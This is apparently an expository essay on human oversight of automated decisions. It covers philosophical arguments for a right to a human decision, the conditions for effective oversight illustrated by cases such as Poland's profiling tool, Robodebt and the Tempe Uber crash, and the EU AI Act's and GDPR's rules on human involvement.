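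The case for human review weakens as systems improve, because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors corrects 30 decisions. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, the review adds 18 errors but still reduces the total. If an improved system gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 6 errors and adds about 20, so the review makes the results worse. To remain useful, the reviewer would have to improve too, or concentrate on the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong.

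Huq thinks something similar happened in American federal courts. The federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. The rise in differences doesn't by itself show that judges made more errors, because judges who were free to consider each defendant's circumstances would give more varied sentences even if every sentence were right. Huq acknowledges that whether a disparity is unwarranted depends on why we punish people. Racial disparities between otherwise similar defendants are much harder to explain away.

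Huq is also sceptical of letting only people who received an unfavourable decision ask for human review, which might seem safer because it leaves the favourable decisions alone. Some of the people who appeal will have good claims, like Catherine Taylor, but others, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will persuade the reviewer without one. Wealth may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. Granting bad claims also harms other people, such as a needier applicant who misses out on the money.

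In the sentencing example, the judges predict reoffending less accurately than the system does, so letting them revise every sentence would probably make the results worse, unless they knew something that the system didn't. Accuracy would mainly be a reason to have people look for kinds of cases that trials of the system never covered.

### Huq's case against a general right

Huq asks more broadly whether people have a right to a human decision when the state hands out benefits or punishments. Since people design and train every such system, he takes the right to mean that a person must exercise judgement after the machine has classified somebody. He examines four kinds of justification: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the way the state reaches its decision, and the effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right.

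People have an interest in taking part in decisions about their own lives. Huq replies that even in a criminal trial, defendants mostly take part through a lawyer, and the law chiefly protects their choice of lawyer. He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike her, and she might prefer a machine. On mercy, he argues that it is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. That seems too quick, because a burglar who has no right to mercy might still have a right to ask somebody for it. But a pardon board could hear the request after the system had passed sentence, so this right wouldn't require a human judge in every case.

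Another complaint is that machines treat people as statistics. Huq illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90 per cent of the time, so its owner, who is out of the room, can be 90 per cent confident that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if the screen had been another colour. If 90 per cent of people who fit a profile are burglars, a court that convicted on this figure alone would convict the innocent ones as readily as the guilty ones. Such convictions would deter nobody, because staying honest would not protect anyone who fitted the profile.

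Huq accepts that this matters for findings about past events, where the aim is to deter or to blame. He doubts that it gives the defendant grounds for complaint, because deterrence is the state's interest, though an innocent defendant would surely disagree. The point doesn't apply to predictions, such as whether a burglar will reoffend. A machine could also use individual evidence, such as fingerprints. So the objection limits what evidence can support a verdict, but it doesn't show that a person must reach the verdict.

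Huq is more worried about the wider effects on society. Because machine decisions are cheap, a state can use its power more easily, and he accepts that keeping a human involved in drone strikes might restrain their use. Machine learning also favours organisations that already have the most data and computing power. But he thinks an individual right to a human decision is a poor remedy, because scattered and vulnerable people would have to use it well enough to shift the balance of power. Audits or breaking up concentrations of power would address these problems more directly.

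Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's common performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, although Huq says more research is needed to work out what this requires. A burglar with this right couldn't insist on a human judge, but could challenge the system for overestimating the risk from people like him. If he won, the correction would help everyone in the same position, whereas a sympathetic judge would help only him.

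Huq doesn't think machines should make decisions with an ethical element, at least until it is possible to "settle morals by machine". That includes much of sentencing, because a judge must answer the moral question of how much punishment a burglar deserves as well as predict whether he will reoffend.

### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, expect the argument that humans are needed to catch machines' errors to lose its force as machines improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they defend human judgement on the ground that, in a democracy, those who judge should be liable to be judged. An AI sentencing system cannot meet this condition because it can never be put on trial, whereas a juror who convicts a burglar today could be tried next year under the same law by another jury.

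Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend this arrangement, which they call role-reversibility, on grounds of equality. When citizens who live under the law also apply it to one another, a conviction is something equals do to an equal, as part of governing themselves. The argument does not rely on people judging more carefully when they could be in the defendant's place, since the sentencing system already produces better results.

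Judges are often unlikely to trade places with the defendants they sentence. A prosperous judge will probably never face a burglary charge, and a middle-aged one can't become a juvenile defendant. But the same law binds them, and that may be enough to make the roles reversible. A more serious objection is that the legislators who approve the sentencing system also live under it. If they could one day be sentenced for burglary, the roles may already be reversible without a human judge in each case.

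A supporter of role-reversibility can reply that legislators who vote on a scale of sentences aren't judging anyone in particular. This is persuasive for the verdict, which condemns one person for one act, and the criminal jury is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example. It is less persuasive for the choice between 18 and 20 months, which can follow from a published scale. Role-reversibility would therefore reserve the verdict for people. It would reserve the sentence too only if fixing the punishment is part of condemning the offender. In that case, a judge would need the power to refuse the system's figure, even if that made sentences somewhat less consistent.

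### Reasons, and someone who can give them

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model for evaluating teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs and couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify using a measure it couldn't explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) uses Bax's question to introduce an argument that institutions owe people explanations.

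The argument starts from three conditions that a right must meet. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden. Vredenburgh calls the interest informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence the rules, plan one's life around them, and challenge mistakes. People need this most in institutions that they can't avoid and in which others have authority over them, such as a criminal court. If the sentencing system has counted somebody else's conviction against a burglar, a right of appeal is of little use to him unless he can find that out.

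Vredenburgh distinguishes three things an explanation might provide: the decision-maker's motives, the causes of the decision, and the reasons that justify it. The proposed right covers causes and justifications, tied to the institution's rules, and experts would provide the explanations free of charge. The right doesn't require a human decision-maker, since an expert could show the burglar which rules and facts led to the 18-month sentence. Having a human decision-maker wouldn't be enough to satisfy it either, because Vredenburgh also applies the right to opaque bureaucracies. The right would, however, rule out a sentencing system that nobody could explain, even a very accurate one.

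Huq is less concerned about whether decisions come with reasons. The state makes many decisions without giving any, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and a machine's designers had reasons for building it as they did. But a burglar who knows why the designers gave weight to previous convictions still doesn't know whether the system has read his own record correctly.

Cox raises a different objection to the explanation argument, which is that human judges do not always give the explanations that critics want from machines. Critics want what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the stated justification matches the reasons that actually produced the decision. According to Cox, even an honest and rational judge will sometimes fail to provide one because of normative uncertainty, or not knowing what one ought to do even with all the facts.

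In Cox's example, Turner takes control of a runaway self-driving car and steers it into a cyclist, Primo, to save a crowd. Primo sues. Judge Mann is torn between two theories of how a judge ought to decide such a case. Primo clearly wins on the first, because nobody may use a person's body merely as a means of saving others, while Turner clearly wins on the second, because public necessity is a complete defence. Mann gives each theory a probability of 0.5 and thinks a mistake would be equally bad either way. It is therefore rational for him to flip a coin, and when he does, Turner wins.

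If Mann wrote in his opinion that he had flipped a coin, his ruling would be wrong on both theories, since both treat the case as having a clear answer. So he writes that public necessity is a complete defence, which is a respectable legal reason for the result, and leaves out the coin flip that actually settled the case. Cox argues that judges also leave out how they decided in less evenly balanced cases, when they weigh the probabilities and the stakes instead of tossing a coin.

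Defenders of human judges therefore face a dilemma. If courts owe people the reasons that actually produced a decision, even conscientious judges sometimes fail to give them, but if a sound justification is enough, a machine may be able to write one. Defenders could answer that judges fail only occasionally, while an opaque system fails every time. Cox replies that even in easy cases an opinion doesn't reveal which theory the judge is following, because all the plausible theories support the same decision. That is true, but it doesn't show that judges and machines are equally opaque. How they compare depends on the system, and this argument for human judges would fail if researchers could build sentencing systems that revealed their reasons more reliably than people do.

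### Who decides what counts as better

Public power also needs authority from citizens. Voters elect a parliament, parliament passes the criminal law and sets up the courts, and judges have the power to punish because they hold office under that law. Someone without that authority could not impose a binding sentence, even if their judgement were perfect.

A parliament could authorise the sentencing system by statute, much as it authorises a table of fixed fines. If it votes on the purposes of punishment and on how heavily previous convictions should count, the sentencing policy can still be traced back to citizens. If it votes only to buy the system, and a contractor's training data determines the answers to those questions, it has left the policy to the contractor. The need for authorisation therefore requires people to make the rules and keep the power to change them, but it does not require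 them to decide each sentence.

Cox's other argument shows why those rules are so hard to settle. People who favour machines often reply to objections by saying that everyone has a right to the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. Cox, whose main example is Huq, objects that we often don't know what a better decision would be. The thought experiment hides this problem. Trials can show that a system is consistent and predicts reoffending well, but they can't show that its sentences are right unless somebody has already decided what sentencing is for.

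A machine that follows only the most plausible theory can make bad decisions, and Cox gives two cases. In the first, the most plausible theory allows a court to rule for either side, while a rival theory says that only the plaintiff should win. Ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories, but the machine might rule for the defendant. The second case concerns the stakes, and it can be applied to sentencing. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that the purpose of sentencing is to prevent crime, and 10 per cent confident that it is to give offenders what they deserve. For a persistent but petty burglar, five years in prison would prevent slightly more crime than one year, so the machine would choose five, even though that is far more than he deserves.

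| Sentence | If prevention is the right aim (90%) | If desert is the right aim (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | Right | Very serious mistake |
| One year | Minor mistake | Right |

If the minor mistake has a badness of 1 and the very serious one a badness of 50, the expected badness of five years is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and that of one year is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One year is the better choice, yet a machine with only the prevention theory built into it would choose five. The calculation requires a common scale for mistakes under the two theories, and Cox warns that there may not be one. But even without exact figures, it can be reckless to ignore a theory just because it is probably wrong.

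This argument counts against machines that follow a single theory, but it doesn't show that humans do better. A judge can be dogmatic too, and Cox notes that computer scientists are working on systems that remain uncertain about their goals. Sentencing involves moral questions, as Huq pointed out in 2020, but that alone isn't enough to keep machines out of it. Cox observes that machines have since learned to imitate moral reasoning and write plausible judicial opinions, so an exclusion based on technical limits may not last.

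Cox thinks the real question is whether to settle our moral uncertainty once, in a rule that covers many cases, or to face it case by case. For self-driving cars, a general rule is probably right, because there is no time to deliberate before a crash. In court, the point may be to confront hard cases directly. Cox offers no general answer. For sentencing, a sensible compromise would be to let the system apply settled rules to ordinary burglaries and have people reconsider the rules when a case exposes a problem with them.

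That gives human judges a specific role in appeals. Some appellants will allege an ordinary error, such as a record that includes someone else's conviction, and the country could use whatever method corrects such errors best, even another machine. Others will argue that the rule is wrong, or that it was written without considering people like them. Their appeals should go to people with the authority to depart from the rule and to publish their reasons, so that the law can develop and parliament can respond. Limiting human review to these appeals also reduces the risk that judges will make good decisions worse.

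Much less of this applies to housing benefit. Refusing a claim doesn't condemn anyone, so role-reversibility gives little reason for a caseworker to make the decision. The rules mostly specify which facts count. A claimant needs a system whose decisions someone can explain to her, and a person with the power to make an exception if the rules don't fit her circumstances.

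## What a person needs in order to oversee an AI system

A housing office can give a caseworker the power to make exceptions by adding a line to her job description, but whether she can use that power depends on what her screen shows, how many files are waiting and how her manager reacts when she changes a draft. Sterz and colleagues assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. To do that reliably, they argue, a person needs causal power, epistemic access (roughly, enough knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. They accept that a different purpose, such as improving accuracy, might lead to a different list.

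### Causal power

An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or to its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone overseeing a system that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power, and neither does an objection that the office ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, as distinct from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a production line for no good reason.

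An auditor could test an oversight post by finding a case in which the overseer disagreed with the system and checking whether her decision changed the outcome. If there is no such case, the overseer could reject a dummy file, and the auditor could check whether the letter goes out anyway.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a profiling tool with an override that worked, at least technically. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the tool's role as advising caseworkers on how to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to job programmes. According to *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, the tool scored each person on 24 data points, some of which came from an interview in which staff had to match open answers to a fixed list. About 30 per cent of people ended up in the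 group for those with serious difficulties, such as chronic disease or addiction, and job centres offered them little.

Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result. Some early statistics indicate that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Niklas says they mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

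The case only partly fits the condition. Where a manager had banned overrides, the button was close to a pseudo-option. Where a manager merely disapproved, the clerk still had causal power, but using it meant going against the manager. A clerk with no time to study the file lacked knowledge rather than power. The low override rate is also weak evidence by itself, because clerks would rarely overrule a very good tool either. There were other reasons to doubt this tool, however. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in a government evaluation 44 per cent of local job centres called it useless in their daily work.

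An override rate can also miss what staff do unofficially. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the tool so seldom overruled it. They found that the clerks' reluctance depended on policy and on how each office worked, and that some staff worked around the tool without openly correcting it. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, cite a case study of loan officers whose main task was to enter data and pass on an AI system's decisions, and who began manipulating the data to influence the result.

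Working around a system is a kind of causal power, and it may have helped some jobseekers and borrowers. But it leaves no record of a disagreement, so no forum can ask about it and the people in charge of the system don't learn that its results are poor. In Poland, the profiling ended only after an outside challenge. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided what data the tool could use, and the government then moved to abolish the tool.

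### Epistemic access

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge needn't be perfect, but Sterz and colleagues point out that she may need to understand the system's inputs as well as its outputs. For instance, the refusal based on a misread redundancy payment looks correct until the caseworker checks where the income figure came from.

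One way to test for this is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers detect, as Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) suggest in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. The test is fair only if reviewers work with their usual screen and time limits. A caseworker who finds the redundancy payment when given half an hour and the complete file may still miss it during normal work.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when this knowledge is missing, although its flight software was conventional automation rather than AI. A system called MCAS adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, the pilots had inadequate training and limited information about MCAS, so they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

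The same weakness can be much harder to see in an office. Police in the Basque Country, and later judges, have used a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores. A judge without that training is free to ignore a score but has no good way of knowing when she should.

### Self-control

Self-control here means that the overseer can choose and carry out any of the actions open to her. Somebody who is severely sleep-deprived or having a seizure lacks it. A healthy person who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles may also lack it, if the work is so dull that nobody could help daydreaming. But self-control doesn't require deliberation. Sterz and colleagues count a worker who hits a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a coworker, as acting with self-control.

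A good test of this condition would have an ordinary, conscientious person work a full shift, with a rare fault staged near the end. A ten-minute demonstration would show very little.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver, whose job was to oversee the car, had been watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that this distraction impaired her ability to act in time and that Uber's design did too little to detect or prevent such distraction.

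The driver's lapse is hard to classify, though it is often taken as a plain failure of attention. She could presumably have put the phone down, which suggests that she had self-control and used it badly. But her job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself. Sterz and colleagues cite research on "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a reliable system because nothing bad happens when they skip a check. They say this carelessness could count as a problem of self-control or of intentions. Either way, Uber could have foreseen that some drivers' attention would drift, and it was up to Uber to choose the safeguards.

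### Fitting intentions

The overseer must also want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrules it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has plenty of power, knowledge and self-control, but he makes the system worse. Ordinary conflicts between duties can also undermine an overseer's intentions. For example, a personnel manager may have to correct unfair rankings while also hiring the candidates who appear strongest.

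It would be more useful to ask what happens to an overseer when she does the job well than to ask people about their intentions, which is unlikely to reveal much. For example, she might miss a target or lose a bonus by stopping a bad decision.

Robodebt, the debt-recovery scheme that Australia ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported to the social security agency, Centrelink. Discrepancies often led to a debt notice. The EDPS says that staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but that many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

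The EDPS presents this as a failure of fitting intentions, and says that staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the notices.

The targets are weak evidence of the staff's own motives and better evidence of management's priorities. A clerk may want every notice to be right but have no time to check them because her manager counts how many she sends. If she can't cancel a notice in practice, she lacks causal power rather than the right motives.

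Organisations can still influence an overseer's intentions. The EDPS describes a study in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Recruiting decent people is therefore unlikely to be enough if their employer has other priorities.

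### Whether the four conditions are enough

Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective if, and only if, she meets all four conditions. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so they summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." The racist admissions officer shows why intentions are a separate condition, since he is fully responsible for what he does but useless as a safeguard.

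An employer who takes away a caseworker's information or her power to change drafts makes her a worse safeguard against errors and makes it less fair to blame her for those that get through.

The claim that the conditions are sufficient is less informative than it sounds, because epistemic access is defined as having enough knowledge to achieve the aims of oversight. Whenever an overseer misses an error, one can therefore say that she didn't know enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power, but they don't say how much any particular job needs. The list is best used to diagnose what is wrong with an oversight job, and can't be used to predict how many errors the overseer will catch.

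The Tempe case is also a problem for the slogan. A driver looking at her phone doesn't know that somebody is crossing the road. If responsibility requires knowledge at that moment, her inattention excuses her, which seems wrong. The obvious fix is to apply the conditions earlier, when she picked up the phone and knew what her job was. That requires a way to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice.

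### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is mainly about autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners had broadly agreed that these needed "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what it was. The paper argues that being in the loop isn't sufficient for control, because a person's whole task might be to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. It proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

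Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons and the facts they depend on, so its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

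The housing office could run a similar test with two files that are identical except that a £6,000 payment is a month's salary in one and redundancy pay in the other. If the software refuses both claims, it isn't tracking the relevant fact, which is whether the applicant has a regular income to pay the rent. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system, so the office as a whole may still meet the condition if caseworkers reliably catch the redundancy payment.

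They deliberately leave open whose reasons the system should track, which could be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. A system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, and distal reasons, such as long-term plans and values. A self-driving car might respond correctly to every reason to brake or give way, yet fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

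Baum and colleagues think that distal reasons pose a particular problem for AI agents. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. But a conversation with an AI agent may not change its underlying dispositions. They conclude that people should write these reasons down in advance, as rules, values and conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to a human.

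The tracing condition, as *Meaningful human control* (2021) summarises it, requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. It rests on the same idea as the example of the driver with epilepsy, that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver's decision to drink.

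They extend this to several people with the example of a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot should check that the cockpit will let him do what he should in an emergency. If he doesn't, he may be responsible for a later collision that he can no longer prevent. If he could not have discovered a fault, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors. In Tempe, responsibility could trace back both to the driver's decision to watch a show and to Uber's decisions about how to keep drivers attentive.

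The four conditions and the two theories of control therefore suit different purposes. An employer designing a reviewer's post would learn more from Sterz and colleagues, because their conditions concern what one person can know and do. Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement, so an office could in principle satisfy them without anyone reviewing individual outputs, if its software handled every kind of income properly and somebody in charge understood it. For the same reason, even an ideal caseworker can't ensure that the office tracks the right reasons if most files never reach her.

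### Blame without control

An overseer in name only can't reduce the risk, but she is still recorded as the overseer. She may then become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but here a person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The person closest to the harm is easy to blame because her action, or her failure to act, came just before it. Many people made decisions about design and staffing much earlier, and some of those decisions may have made her failure likely. The EDPS quotes Elish's observation that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute, as happened in an Air France crash. When a designer relies on such a handover and it goes wrong, the operator will be seen as the one who failed.

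The Tempe crash is only a partial example, because the safety driver chose to watch a show and deserves some of the blame. She becomes a crumple zone to the extent that people blame only her and overlook Uber's design. The caseworker with ninety seconds per file is a clearer example.

Nominal oversight can be worse than having no reviewer. *Humanwashing* compares vague talk of a "human in the loop" with greenwashing, and quotes the researcher Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. With a reviewer in place, the housing office can say that a trained member of staff approved the refusal, instead of having to defend its software. Blaming her may still fail in court, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note.

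### An experiment on felt responsibility

The drone study in *Don't blame me* tested whether overseers themselves feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying autonomously. In each video, the drone ran into a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, for example flying higher or landing immediately.

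The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the action that would save the drone was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

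Participants with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six options, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The table shows the results of a statistical test comparing all four groups. A larger H means that the groups' ratings differed more, and p is the probability of differences at least that large if the number of options had no effect.

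| Judgement about the crash | H | p |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own responsibility | 98.87 | below 0.001 |
| Participant's own causal part | 58.58 | below 0.001 |
| Participant's own knowledge | 18.56 | below 0.001 |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | below 0.01 |
| The developer's responsibility | not given | not significant |

In this experiment, having the software restrict people's options improved their performance only when it left them nothing to decide. People with one option, which was the right answer, saved more drones than any other group. Reducing six options to four or two brought no significant improvement.

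Faas and colleagues, reporting on the same experiment in 2024, also found that the effects on motivation grew over time. After the first flight, people with one option rated their autonomy at about 4.3 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for people with six. After the last flight, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.8. People with one option also came to find the work less meaningful, with their ratings falling from 5.0 to 4.5, while those of people with six options went from 5.3 to 5.4. This decline matters because people may do such a job for years, though an experiment with ten short videos can't show how far it would go.

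*Don't blame me* concludes that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But the final drone flight supports a more worrying reading, because no participant could have prevented the crash. People with six options had no more power over it than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. The appearance of choice seems to have been enough, so an employer could give staff several useless buttons and find them willing to take the blame. The paper also warns against such pseudo-choices.

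The participants were inexperienced, the drones were simulated and nobody faced real consequences. The ratings also measure how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. So an overseer's willingness to accept blame is poor evidence that she had control.

### What the organisation has to provide

Naming an individual overseer is still useful if that person has real power, since the moral crumple zone is an objection to giving people responsibility without power. A claimant knows whom to approach, and somebody has a duty to notice when the same mistake recurs. Baum and colleagues extend Kiener's idea of answerability without fault to a person who sets an AI agent's limits in advance, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. That is reasonable only if the opportunity was real, which depends largely on her employer.

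A person overseeing an AI system needs enough time, and how much depends on the task. The EDPS points out that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions. Such a budget would show that some promises of careful scrutiny can't be kept. For example, if four caseworkers share 10,000 drafts a month and each spends 150 hours reviewing them, they have 3.6 minutes per draft.

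Training should include mistakes the system has actually made. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who encounter errors in training can become better at spotting them. Staff also need to know when their organisation expects them to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that many organisations give operators no clear protocol.

A caseworker's authority has to cover more than a single file. If she sees the same error for the fifth time, she should be able to take it to someone who can suspend the system. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that organisations name a person responsible for the safety of the whole system and decide in advance at what level of failure they will stop it.

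Protection from reprisal is harder to guarantee, because routine paperwork can put pressure on overseers, just as an angry manager can. Sterz and colleagues note that if overseers must file a report only when they override the system, some will let a bad output stand to avoid justifying themselves. The office could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the caseworker accepted the draft. Secure contracts help too, since a temporary worker has more to lose by being difficult.

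Kasneci and Kasneci call an arrangement without these things "fictional human oversight", and suggest monitoring how long reviews take, how often reviewers override the system and how many planted errors they catch. These measures work best together. If caseworkers approve 99 per cent of drafts unchanged, the system may be excellent, or the caseworkers may not be checking its work. But if they also miss 45 of 50 planted errors, the office can no longer claim that their approval is a safeguard. It should then change the job so that caseworkers can catch errors, or drop the review and name the manager who chose to run the system without one.

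## How laws define meaningful human involvement

Before an office drops a review that catches nothing, it has to check whether doing so is legal. If it keeps the review, the question is whether the review legally counts as human involvement. Legislators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California have given different answers.

One hard case helps to compare them. A clerk in a housing office approves 400 of an AI system's decisions every working day and has never overridden one. If she works for eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds per decision. Suppose the office's own tests show that 3 per cent of the decisions are wrong. She then receives about 12 wrong decisions a day, and the chance of a day with none is roughly 1 in 200,000, so she must be approving mistakes. Without such tests, her record would be much weaker evidence of this.

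### What the AI Act requires of the provider

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the clerk's system would qualify if she worked in, say, Dublin. *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online with amendments up to July 2026, requires the provider (the organisation that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

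A provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a screen that shows the payslip beside the draft. It can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as having a second person read every refusal. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable the overseer to:

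- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

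In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the list covers knowledge and causal power but barely addresses whether the overseer has any reason to use them. The provision on automation bias also requires little. A provider has to make it possible for the clerk to remain aware of the bias, and a warning on her login screen might be enough, though she could be aware of it and still approve all 400 drafts.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, two checkers who judge independently will both confirm only one in a hundred, but if one copies the other, the figure stays at one in ten. The two-person rule doesn't apply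 to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems.

### What the deployer has to provide

The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, covers the clerk's working conditions. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It may still organise its own staff and resources, and the article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file.

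An inspector who thought 72 seconds was too short would therefore have to argue that the clerk lacked "necessary support". The office might reply that most files are simple. The outcome would depend on what the files contain and how long a careful person takes to read one.

The inspector would have some evidence. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and the clerk approves about 50,000 decisions in that time. If the logs record her responses, the inspector will see that she has never disagreed. The office must also monitor the system. If the office has reason to think that normal use may present a risk, as the Act defines it, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend the system.

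Neither article requires that anyone ever override the system. The provider can comply by supplying a working override, and the deployer by putting a capable, well-supported person in charge of it. The clerk's record is still a good reason to investigate whether she has the ability and support the law requires. If the office had measured the 3 per cent error rate and done nothing about her record, its position would be much weaker, because it would know that its safeguard was failing.

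The deployer must tell claimants that they are subject to a high-risk system, even if the system only assists a human decision-maker. This protection doesn't depend on how well the clerk does the work.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these duties binds the Dublin office yet. Most rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits, recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

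A high-risk system already in use on the starting date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely without meeting Articles 14 and 26, as long as it made no significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If the Dublin office installs its system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, the clerk could keep working as she does now for almost three more years without breaching the AI Act.

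The same regulation softened a general duty on training, so providers and deployers now have to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough. Article 26 separately requires that overseers have the necessary training.

### "Solely automated" decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The office already has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit plainly meets that test. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.

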